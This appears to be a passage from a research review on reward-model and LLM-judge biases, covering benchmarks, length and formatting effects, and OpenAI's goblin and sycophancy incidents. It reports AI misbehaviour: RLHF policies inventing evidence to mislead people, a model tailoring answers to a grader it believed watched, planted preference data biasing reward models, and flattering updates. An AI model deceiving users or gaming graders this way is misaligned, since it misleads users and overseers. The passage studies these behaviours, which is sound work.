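The researchers tested 22 evaluators on two tasks. In the first, a language model receives a checklist of the constraints and decides whether the answer satisfies each one. The answer's score is the fraction of constraints it satisfies. In the second, the evaluator gets no checklist. Language models compare the answers two at a time, and the researchers combine the verdicts into a ranking. Dedicated reward models can do only the second task, since they rate an answer as a whole and don't check items on a list.

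| Evaluator | Tau with a checklist | Tau for overall ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.755 | Not measured |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.609 | Not reported |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | – | 0.133 |
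| InternLM2-20B-Reward (reward model) | – | 0.040 |

By the rough conversion, people put 88% of pairs in the right order, Gemini-3-Pro 80%, and the best dedicated reward model 57%. But the people and the reward model did different tasks, and the people had a checklist. Without it, they might also have overlooked constraints, so the gap between the human score of 0.755 and the reward model's 0.133 doesn't measure how much worse reward models are than people. It is fairer to compare the reward model with Gemini-3-Flash, which scored 0.513 on the same task.

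### Why a checklist helps

Every general language model that did both tasks ranked answers better with the checklist. Without it, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-mini did slightly worse, while Llama-3.3-70B lost most of its ability to rank. This is probably because the checklist identifies the constraints, and a weaker judge may not find them all in a long instruction. The checklist may not account for the whole difference, though, because one task scores answers individually and the other compares them in pairs.

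People had also corrected these checklists by hand. Developers who use checklist scores as training rewards often have a language model write the list, and the model being trained gets no reward for following a constraint that the list omits.

Even with a good checklist, judges are too lenient. The answers satisfied 74.6% of all constraints, so a judge that approved everything would usually be right. Wen and colleagues therefore calculated separate F1 scores for satisfied and violated constraints. Each score combines the share of cases a judge finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Approving everything would earn about 0.85 for satisfied constraints and 0 for violated ones. The judges differed mainly in how well they caught violations. Qwen-3-32B scored 0.853 for satisfied constraints and 0.336 for violated ones, while Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.909 and 0.681, much closer to the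 human annotators' 0.923 and 0.744.

In IF-RewardBench, judges did best on numerical limits and formats. They did worst on constraints about style and about the situation or role to adopt, such as answering as Churchill near the end of the Second World War. The gap between judges and people was also widest on these constraints. A judge that can't tell whether an answer stays in character could instead reward any colourful or fluent voice, though the benchmark doesn't test whether this happens.

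When the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions, some evaluators responded to the lower-priority one, preferring answers that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt. About 50 of the benchmark's instructions come from a collection in which such conflicts are common. On these, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a tau of −0.474 and the best reward model −0.489, far worse than chance. These instructions do not explain the reward model's low average, which would rise only to about 0.18 without them.

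Wen and colleagues tested how much ranking ability matters in practice by having judges pick the best of eight answers to each of 300 new instructions. Llama-3.1-8B, whose overall rankings on IF-RewardBench had a tau of 0.000, picked answers that satisfied 79.6% of the constraints on average. GPT-5-mini's picks satisfied 85.7%. The difference is modest because most of the answers already satisfied most constraints. A policy in training has more freedom to change its answers, so a poor judge could have a different effect there.

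### Asking about one quality and getting another

A checklist is useful only if the judge answers the questions on it, but learned evaluators can confuse one criterion with another, as Hosking and colleagues' raters did with relevance and accuracy.

Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a large reward model from NVIDIA, gives an answer separate scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. Correct answers should get higher correctness scores than wrong ones, regardless of length. Liu, Yao and colleagues plotted the scores and found a clear separation between right and wrong answers only for safety questions. On mathematics and code, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. This overlap shows that a score labelled "correctness" can carry little information about whether an answer is correct. It doesn't prove that verbosity influenced the scores, because the model may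 have been unable to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones.

Liu, Shi and colleagues tested 15 ways of judging with 25 open language models. With a simple prompt that asked which answer was better, the models averaged 53.5% accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. When the models first compared the answers on several aspects, the average fell to 42.3% if they did this in separate steps and 40.8% if they did it all at once. Stronger models lost accuracy too. The best result for any of the 25 fell from 83.1% with the simple prompt to 73.0% with separate steps.

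On the natural pairs, comparing aspects in separate steps slightly improved the average, from 74.7% to 77.1%, as one would expect if each aspect earned some credit. In these pairs, the answer that follows the instruction is usually also good in other respects, so the extra aspects support the right choice. In the adversarial pairs, a well-written answer to the wrong question can win on clarity, depth and tone and lose only on instruction-following. The tides rubric had the same problem when it counted the one-sentence limit as one of five items.

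Scoring criteria separately doesn't always make judgements worse. Zhang and colleagues compared UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, with data in which GPT-4 gave only an overall preference. In UltraFeedback, preferred and rejected answers differed less in formatting. The datasets contain different answers, so the scoring method may not be the cause. IF-RewardBench's checklists also split the judgement into parts, but every item comes from the instruction, so an answer that breaks a limit can't make up for it by being clear or thorough unless the user asked for that too.

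### What the low scores mean

The reward models' near-zero scores on IF-RewardBench show that obeying one more constraint has little effect on the score a reward model gives an answer, compared with whatever else varies between answers by the same writer. They can't show that reward models reward style, because IF-RewardBench deliberately excludes pairs in which style favoured the worse answer. A reward model would score close to zero whether it strongly favoured long answers or ignored length.

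The Skywork model scored 88.1% on LLMBar's adversarial pairs but ranked only about 57% of IF-RewardBench's pairs correctly. Many of LLMBar's wrong answers respond to a different request, which an evaluator can detect from the general topic. In IF-RewardBench, all the answers attempt the same request, and the worse one may have missed only one constraint out of five. LLMBar has also been public since 2023, so developers could have trained on similar pairs. Either way, a high LLMBar score doesn't show that an evaluator checks the details of an instruction. There is also no reason to assume that the Skywork model rewarded length instead, since the recent Skywork models in *One Bias After Another* gave long answers lower scores.

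InternLM2-20B-Reward, an older reward model, has been tested on both kinds of benchmark. On RM-Bench, it chose the right answer 71.6% of the time when the styles matched and 50.7% when the wrong answer had the richer style, so style clearly influenced it. On IF-RewardBench, where style was roughly balanced, its tau was 0.040, so extra constraints had almost no influence. The two results together, but neither alone, support the claim that this reward model responds to style where it should respond to the instruction.

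The evidence still has a gap because RM-Bench tested style against correctness, not against following a constraint. The same model also scored 71.8% on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, so it usually rated the answer that followed the instruction above a better-looking answer to the wrong question. A direct test would rewrite the worse answer in each IF-RewardBench pair in a richer style, as RM-Bench does with answers that contain factual errors.

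### When the right style depends on the prompt

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) keeps the answers the same and changes the prompt. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. The models then wrote a prompt for each answer that makes it the most suitable of the four. For example, when the task is to define armed robbery, a terse, formal answer suits a user who wants a precise legal definition, while a long, chatty one suits someone explaining the term to teenagers at a safety workshop.

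In this design, an evaluator with a fixed preference scores no better than chance. For any two answers, one prompt makes the first answer right and another makes the second right. An evaluator that ignores the prompt prefers the same answer both times and is right once, so it scores 50%. If it has to pick the best of four, it scores 25%. This holds whether it favors long answers, short answers or no particular style.

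The best reward model on pairs, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored 70.0%. If it never switched in the wrong direction, it changed its choice with the prompt for 40% of pairs and stuck with one answer for the other 60%, whichever style the user wanted. Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model, did best at picking one answer out of four, with 49.3% to the Skywork model's 49.2%. Evaluators taken directly from DPO-trained policies scored about 55% on pairs, little better than an evaluator that ignored the prompt would.

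Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice without changing what the user wanted. The Skywork model ranked the four answers in the same order for all three wordings 58% of the time. Qwen3-235B, asked to write out a full ranking, kept the same order only 16% of the time, although its accuracy on pairs was almost as high as Skywork's. The test is strict, since four answers have 24 possible orders, but the result shows that a large judge's ranking can depend on how the user phrases a request.

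It isn't clear how high a good evaluator should score, because the researchers inspected a fifth of the tasks by hand but did not measure how often people would choose the intended answer. Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and many prompts describe a situation and leave the evaluator to infer the right style. Some of the misses may therefore be reasonable disagreements about what style suits, for example, a workshop for teenagers. An explicit limit such as "answer in one sentence" leaves less room for interpretation.

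## Training experiments: what a model learns from a biased evaluator

Benchmarks and matched pairs test an evaluator on existing answers. During training, the policy keeps writing new answers for the evaluator to score. If the evaluator prefers a spurious feature, the effect on what the policy writes depends on how strong the preference is and how tightly the developers hold the policy to its starting point.

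### How a small bonus becomes a strong habit

To limit reward hacking, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to instruction $x$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

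where both averages run over the policy's own answers and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Each answer's new probability is its old probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rescaling is the same for every answer to an instruction, so the odds of one answer against another change by a factor of exp((difference in reward)/β).

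Suppose two answers follow the instruction equally well, but one contains a list and earns a spurious bonus of 0.2. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.2 means that only 55% of people would prefer the list. With a β of 0.1, however, training multiplies the odds of the answer with the list by e², or about 7.4. If the starting model wrote the two answers equally often, the trained policy writes the one with the list 88% of the time.

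| Answers with a list before training | After, β = 0.2 | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 86% |
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 36% |

Only the ratio of the bonus to β matters, so multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Any credit the evaluator gives for following instructions offsets the bonus but may not cancel it. If the user asked for no lists and the evaluator adds 0.1 for complying, a list still scores 0.1 higher than plain prose, and training multiplies the odds of a list over prose by 2.7.

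Real training runs stop before they reach this optimum, and a policy doesn't learn about each prompt separately, so the formula indicates the direction and rough size of the change. The formula applies to every rewarded feature at once, which helps explain why penalizing only length made a policy overconfident in an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues.

In best-of-n selection, a simpler method, developers keep the highest-scoring of $n$ answers from an unchanged policy. If the answers are equally good and a share $p$ has the rewarded feature, the winner has it with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, because it lacks the feature only when all $n$ answers do. A feature found in 10% of answers appears in 57% of winners when $n$ is 8 and 97% when $n$ is 32. This is an upper limit, because real answers also differ in quality.

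### Longer answers and better answers

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports the founding experiment on length. Earlier researchers had noticed that answers grew longer in training but largely dismissed this as a side effect of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models and policies based on Llama-7B, a small language model, on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to open questions. Stack uses upvotes on technical answers from the Stack Exchange websites. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, one of them from a prompt designed to make it worse.

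To measure how much of the reward gain came from longer answers rather than better ones, the researchers grouped the answers from before and after training by length, in bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one). They calculated the change in average reward within each bin, then averaged these changes over all bins to get the gain at equal length. The rest of the gain came from answers getting longer.

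| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain made at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
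| Win rate over the starting model, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

In the WebGPT data, the longer answer won only slightly more than half the time, which would give length a weight of 0.23 in the earlier worked example. Yet the reward model's scores followed length closely, and the policy's answers more than doubled in length. The reward model had apparently learned little besides length. It picked the winner in only 61.5% of held-out pairs, and throughout training it gave the two answers in most pairs nearly equal scores. Most of the pairs it was confident about fit the rule that longer is better, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually picked the longer answer.

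The 2% figure is imprecise because few bins contained WebGPT answers from both before and after training. A second run with a drift penalty three times as strong kept the lengths closer together, and the share rose to 15%. The gain is also measured in the reward model's own score, so it shows what the model rewarded but doesn't establish whether the longer answers were better.

Singhal and colleagues next replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on length, with the score rising up to a target length and falling beyond it. Judges built on OpenAI's models preferred the resulting model's answers over the starting model's about as often as they did for a model trained with the learned reward. This suggests but does not prove that the reward models had contributed only a preference for length.

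However, length alone didn't explain the judges' preferences. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers than the length-trained policy did, but these won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Training for length without the drift penalty did little better, at 53% and 51%. The researchers suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive. That fits Hu and colleagues' view that evaluators often reward the information in longer answers. The judges may also have been biased toward length, so the experiment can't show how much of the extra length was useful.

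Stack is the main exception, since about half of its reward gain remains when comparing answers of equal length. This may be partly because its answers started close to the 256-token limit and had little room to grow. A reward model trained on preferences for harmless answers is a clearer exception. Its scores fell as answers got longer (a correlation of about −0.3), and PPO didn't lengthen the answers at all. The algorithm was the same, so the lengthening in the other runs must depend on which answers the reward model scores highly.

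An experiment with the Stack data supports this. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often, then trained a new reward model. With this reward model, the policy's answers shrank from 203 tokens to 148, and the judges preferred them to the standard run's answers 57% of the time. Balancing the data did not work on RLCD, where the correlation with length only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, or on WebGPT, where the reward model became barely more accurate than chance.

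In a follow-up with DPO, Singhal and colleagues again found that answers got longer on all three datasets, and WebGPT answers grew from 100 to 164 tokens. Lamparth and colleagues describe the link between reward and length as a recurring finding in later work with both methods. But the direction of the link depends on the evaluator. Some newer reward models in *One Bias After Another* gave lower scores to long correct solutions, and by the same formula a policy trained on those scores should learn to write shorter ones.

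### Planting a preference for bold text and lists

Zhang and colleagues deliberately added a bias to their data, whereas Singhal and colleagues studied one that was already there. Zhang and colleagues removed all answers with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added a few pairs in which the two answers differed only in that formatting and the formatted one was the winner. They trained reward models on the mixture and tested them on 200 matched pairs for each feature.

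| Planted pairs as a share of the data | Chose the bold version | Chose the version with a list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The planted 0.70% amounted to at most about 500 pairs. That was enough partly because nothing else in the dataset contradicted them. In an ordinary dataset, formatted answers sometimes lose, so the same 500 pairs would probably have less effect.

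The researchers then used a reward model with both biases to train an 8-billion-parameter policy that rarely used bold text. They compared three methods. In offline DPO, the reward model ranks only answers from the starting model. In iterative DPO, it ranks new answers from the current policy in each of three rounds. In PPO, it scores new answers throughout training. For reference, the table includes two policies that other groups trained from the same starting model without planted pairs.

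| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | School mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 73.6% |
| Other group's iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% | 82.1% |
| Other group's PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% | 74.1% |

The odds of bold text rose about twelvefold with offline DPO and a hundredfold with iterative DPO. Once a policy uses more bold text, its next batch of answers contains more of it for the reward model to reward. Iterative DPO also resets the reference model after each round, so the drift penalty applies only to changes since the last reset, and the increases from successive rounds multiply.

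The policies' scores on mathematics and coding tests changed by only a few points, but their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval, a general benchmark judged by GPT-4, rose from 10% to between 21% and 33%. Some of that improvement may be due to formatting, since GPT-4 Turbo preferred bold text and lists in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

Ordinary preference data can be enough to teach a policy to use bold text often, which makes the planted pairs look less important. One policy trained without the planted bias used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any policy trained with it. In a separate test with a policy that already formatted heavily, even the reward model trained without any formatted answers increased the use of bold text and lists, though the planted biases increased it further. Zhang and colleagues also tested evaluators' preferences for emojis, but trained policies only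 with the bold and list biases.

Best-of-n selection had a milder effect. As the number of candidates grew, the share of winners with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%. If bold text alone had decided the winner, doubling the number of candidates once would have raised the share to 67%, so differences in the rest of the answer clearly still affected the scores.

### When the prompt asks for a different format

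Using more bold text in answers to open questions usually breaks no instruction, but a formatting bias is more serious when the user has asked for a particular format. Wang, Shi and colleagues report in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when they applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to industrial products, the trained models tended to write in a specific format regardless of what the prompt requested.

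Their explanation is that Bradley-Terry training uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so a reward model could add 5 points to every answer to one prompt without changing its loss. Suppose every training answer to a request for an academic paper is a paper, and every answer to a request for a brief is a brief, so no pair compares the two formats. Training then doesn't prevent the reward model from scoring papers 5 points higher than briefs on average. Because the model reads the prompt and the answer as one text, it may add those points when the answer looks like a paper instead of when the prompt requests one.

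The extra points an evaluator gives for the style of a paper do no harm as long as each answer has the requested format, so held-out pairs of such answers wouldn't reveal the bias. But when asked for a brief, the policy may happen to write in the style of a paper. If the extra points outweigh the penalty for ignoring the request, training makes such answers more common.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, in simple language. An ordinary reward model scored an actual advertisement −3.15 and a technical article about a "Smart Health Plate" −3.01, the highest score of any format they compared. With a β of 0.1, that gap of 0.14 would multiply the odds of the article over the advertisement by four.

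This is the clearest case of a correlated feature displacing the instruction. The user asked for an advertisement, and the reward model scored a technical article higher. This can happen without biased labels, because nobody has to have preferred the technical article. The training data didn't determine how the two formats should compare, as in the identifiability problem from the theory. The example covers a single prompt and the score gap is small, so it doesn't show how often reward models rank formats in the wrong order.

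### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Readers notice bold type or the wrong format more easily than a persuasive manner. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training against an imperfect reward also makes a policy better at misleading people.

For the main task, the policy had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO, using either a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments or one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. In a programming task, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem and 0 otherwise, which imitated the few simple tests that people had written in a pilot study.

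The researchers then showed people answers from before and after training without revealing which was which. The 35 evaluators of the reading task had three minutes per question and could read the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong judgements, before → after training | Wrong answers that people accepted, before → after |
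|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' actual accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward model, people's judgments ended up less accurate than chance. They hadn't become careless, because they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after it. The last column counts only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase.

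The policy invented evidence for wrong answers both before and after training. Before training, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and an argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented statistics and selective quotations convinced more people. The trained policy also wrote programs that were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote, even when the programs were wrong. Control policies trained on true correctness became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

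The evidence that ordinary training does this is much weaker than the table suggests. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and reported serious problems. In the reading task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The policy saw only a short opening part of the passage, and GPT-4o estimated that about 86–88% of the questions couldn't be answered from it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

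They then gave the policy and the reward model the full passages, switched to a newer language model that could fit them, and had it reason before answering. Training with the general reward model then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement depended on access to the text. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the experiment with the task-specific reward model. This problem affects the programming results less, although the setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

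According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the missing information as realistic for human evaluation. The defense has some merit, since people often judge answers without time to read the sources. But the original paper didn't mention these restrictions and described its training as standard practice.

The reward model's check was right 50% of the time, so in the terms of the earlier worked example it had a weight of zero, and only manner was left to reward. The human results are evidence that a policy trained under those conditions can learn a manner that persuades people who took no part in the training, even when they have the passage in front of them. The rerun suggests that when the evaluator can check the answer, being right may be the easier way to earn a reward.

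### Acquired habits and reward-seeking

A policy may write long answers because training made them more likely, or because it uses information about how a grader will score them. The two behaviours can look identical during training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second one reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project of OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research. They contrast it with narrow habits, such as always adding a marker that skips difficult software tests, which a model can learn without reasoning about rewards.

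One example involves a model late in its reinforcement-learning training. The user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained stray metadata indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. A habit of writing even numbers could have produced the same answer, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was responding to the grader.

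Such reasoning isn't a reliable measure, because a model can act on a belief without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the beliefs directly. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented news articles, papers and textbooks according to which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. A second copy read the reverse. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies use list comprehensions:

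$$\text{Grader gap} = \text{rate}_{\text{grader for, leadership against}} - \text{rate}_{\text{grader against, leadership for}}.$$

If one copy uses list comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the other in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points. If the model used them purely out of habit, both copies would use them equally often and the gap would be zero. The experiment sets the grader against another authority because a model told only that graders like list comprehensions might infer that users like them too.

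The researchers applied this test at several stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. In honesty tests, too, the late version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, the researchers measured an open model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after others had trained it to exploit its rewards, and found that the gap rose from 33 to 86 points.

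The 33 points for the unmodified model show that reward-seeking is a matter of degree. But the tests concerned coding style and honesty, and o3's capabilities training differs from training a small chatbot on preference data. The exponential formula can explain the longer answers and extra bold text in the experiments above without assuming that the model has beliefs about graders, so a verbose policy is not by itself evidence of reward-seeking.

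What developers can learn from testing a policy depends on whether it pads answers out of habit or to seek reward. A habit should show up in a test whether or not the policy has any information about the grader. A reward-seeking policy might write concisely when it believes the grader penalises padding, and pad when it believes otherwise. To tell the two apart, researchers could instil opposite beliefs about the grader's preferred length in two copies of a policy, then give both the same request for a one-sentence answer.

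## Cases from deployed chatbots and public leaderboards

Most of the experiments above used small models trained against a single reward. A commercial chatbot learns from many rewards, and its developer changes several of them between versions, so an unwanted habit is harder to trace. OpenAI has published accounts of two such habits in ChatGPT, mentioning goblins often and flattering users.

### A reward for a nerdy personality

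OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the most detailed published account of a persona reward going wrong. Until March 2026, ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt instructed the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor who punctures pretension with humour. OpenAI trained the model to adopt this personality using a reward signal that gave higher scores to answers in the nerdy style, but the signal also turned out to give higher scores to metaphors about creatures.

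OpenAI first measured ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't seem alarming at the time.

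After a bigger rise in goblin mentions with GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked at where they appeared. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. This alone doesn't show that the reward was the cause, because a prompt that asks for playful language could have the same effect.

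OpenAI then had Codex, its coding agent, compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out from the other reward signals, scoring the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

That percentage counts datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores were. OpenAI also doesn't state how many datasets it audited. The smallest number consistent with the percentage is 21, with 16 of them favouring creatures. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, at least 16 of 21 would favour creatures about one time in 75, so the direction is probably not due to chance. But the answers were not matched pairs, and an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways too. OpenAI wanted this signal to reward playfulness,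 so creature words may have earned points themselves or only accompanied a playful manner that did. Training would make them more common in either case.

### How the goblins spread

OpenAI applied this reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but creature words increased during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. Training seems to have raised the odds of these words by a similar factor in both cases, though the absolute increase was much larger under the Nerdy prompt, where they were already more common. For example, if goblins had first appeared in 1 of every 100 Nerdy answers and 1 of every 7,800 others, a tripling would have brought them to 3 in 100 and 3 in 7,800.

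In this case, the developers used the evaluator only when the prompt called for the persona, but the policy still showed part of the persona on other prompts. Testing how the evaluator scores plain answers to plain questions would not have predicted this. The case differs from the prompt-free reward that Mao and colleagues measured, where the evaluator itself ignores the instruction.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word. The policy then uses the word more often in answers it generates during training. Developers reuse some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples and so makes it even more likely to produce the word. Fine-tuning can also pass the habit to a later model that was never trained with the original reward.

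A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. This fits the last two steps of the loop. But GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the old reward may also have affected it directly. OpenAI reports no training run with only the reward or only the reused examples, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

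OpenAI retired the personality in March, which reduced creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking. For later training, it removed the reward signal and filtered out data containing creature words. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to the model's Codex prompt to suppress mentions of goblins, and published a command for users who wanted them back. The instruction suppresses the habit but doesn't remove it from the model. Removing the reward and the examples addresses the suspected causes, but OpenAI gave no figures from a model trained after those changes.

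Filtering by word also works only for words that somebody has noticed. The blogger Bogdanovici argues that if goblins are filtered out, a model will use another marker of the same style. That is speculation, but the raccoons and pigeons suggest that the habit was never tied to a single word.

Bogdanovici also points out that OpenAI's account lacks absolute rates, confidence intervals and any estimate of how much each cause contributed. Without the rates, it is hard to judge how serious the problem was. Based on the published shares, even if every Nerdy response had mentioned one goblin, other responses would have averaged only about 1.3 mentions per hundred, and the true figure must have been lower.

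Outsiders can't repeat the audit because OpenAI published neither the reward signal nor the training data, but they could see the symptom. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes a post by the academic Ethan Mollick from the day before OpenAI's report. Mollick reasoned that developers keep system prompts as short as possible, so the model would presumably mention goblins a lot without the instruction not to.

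### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update because of sycophancy, a habit that was more harmful and harder to count. The update reached all ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

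OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned the ratings into a reward, but presumably a learned evaluator had to predict them for new responses.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter report from a few days earlier, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It described thumbs ratings as one of the signals OpenAI uses to teach its models, but didn't mention that a reward based on them was new in this update. The later report is more specific. It says that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI was also more cautious in this report, calling the explanation an early assessment and writing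 only that the changes may have played a part in the sycophancy.

An invented example shows how a new signal can have this effect even if every signal works as before. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on predicted user ratings. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the flattering answer is 0.4 behind overall, but at 60% it is 0.2 ahead. With a drift penalty β of 0.1, full optimisation would divide the odds of the flattering answer by about 55 in the first case and multiply them by about 7 in the second.

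Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy. OpenAI hadn't told the experts who tried the model to look for it either, although some of them reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed this impression against the favourable numbers and launched the update.

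The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it measured much the same thing. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users rate flattery highly, a policy trained on their ratings will flatter them and then do well in a test that uses those ratings.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

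The episode is strong evidence that approval-seeking behaviour can get through a large developer's checks and reach the public, but much weaker evidence that the thumbs ratings caused it. OpenAI reversed the whole update at once, and published neither a comparison with only the ratings removed nor a measurement of sycophancy before and after. The matched-pair tests are better evidence that reward models can favour a user's wrong suggestion.

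Neither case helps much in estimating how common such habits are, because both come from the same company and both were conspicuous enough for people to complain. "Goblin" is also a rare word that is easy to count, whereas a reward that made every answer slightly longer or more confident might never lead to an investigation.

### Taking length out of AlpacaEval

OpenAI misjudged one update because users approved of it. Public leaderboards rank models by similar judgments from human voters or an LLM judge, and their operators have tried to correct for style statistically.

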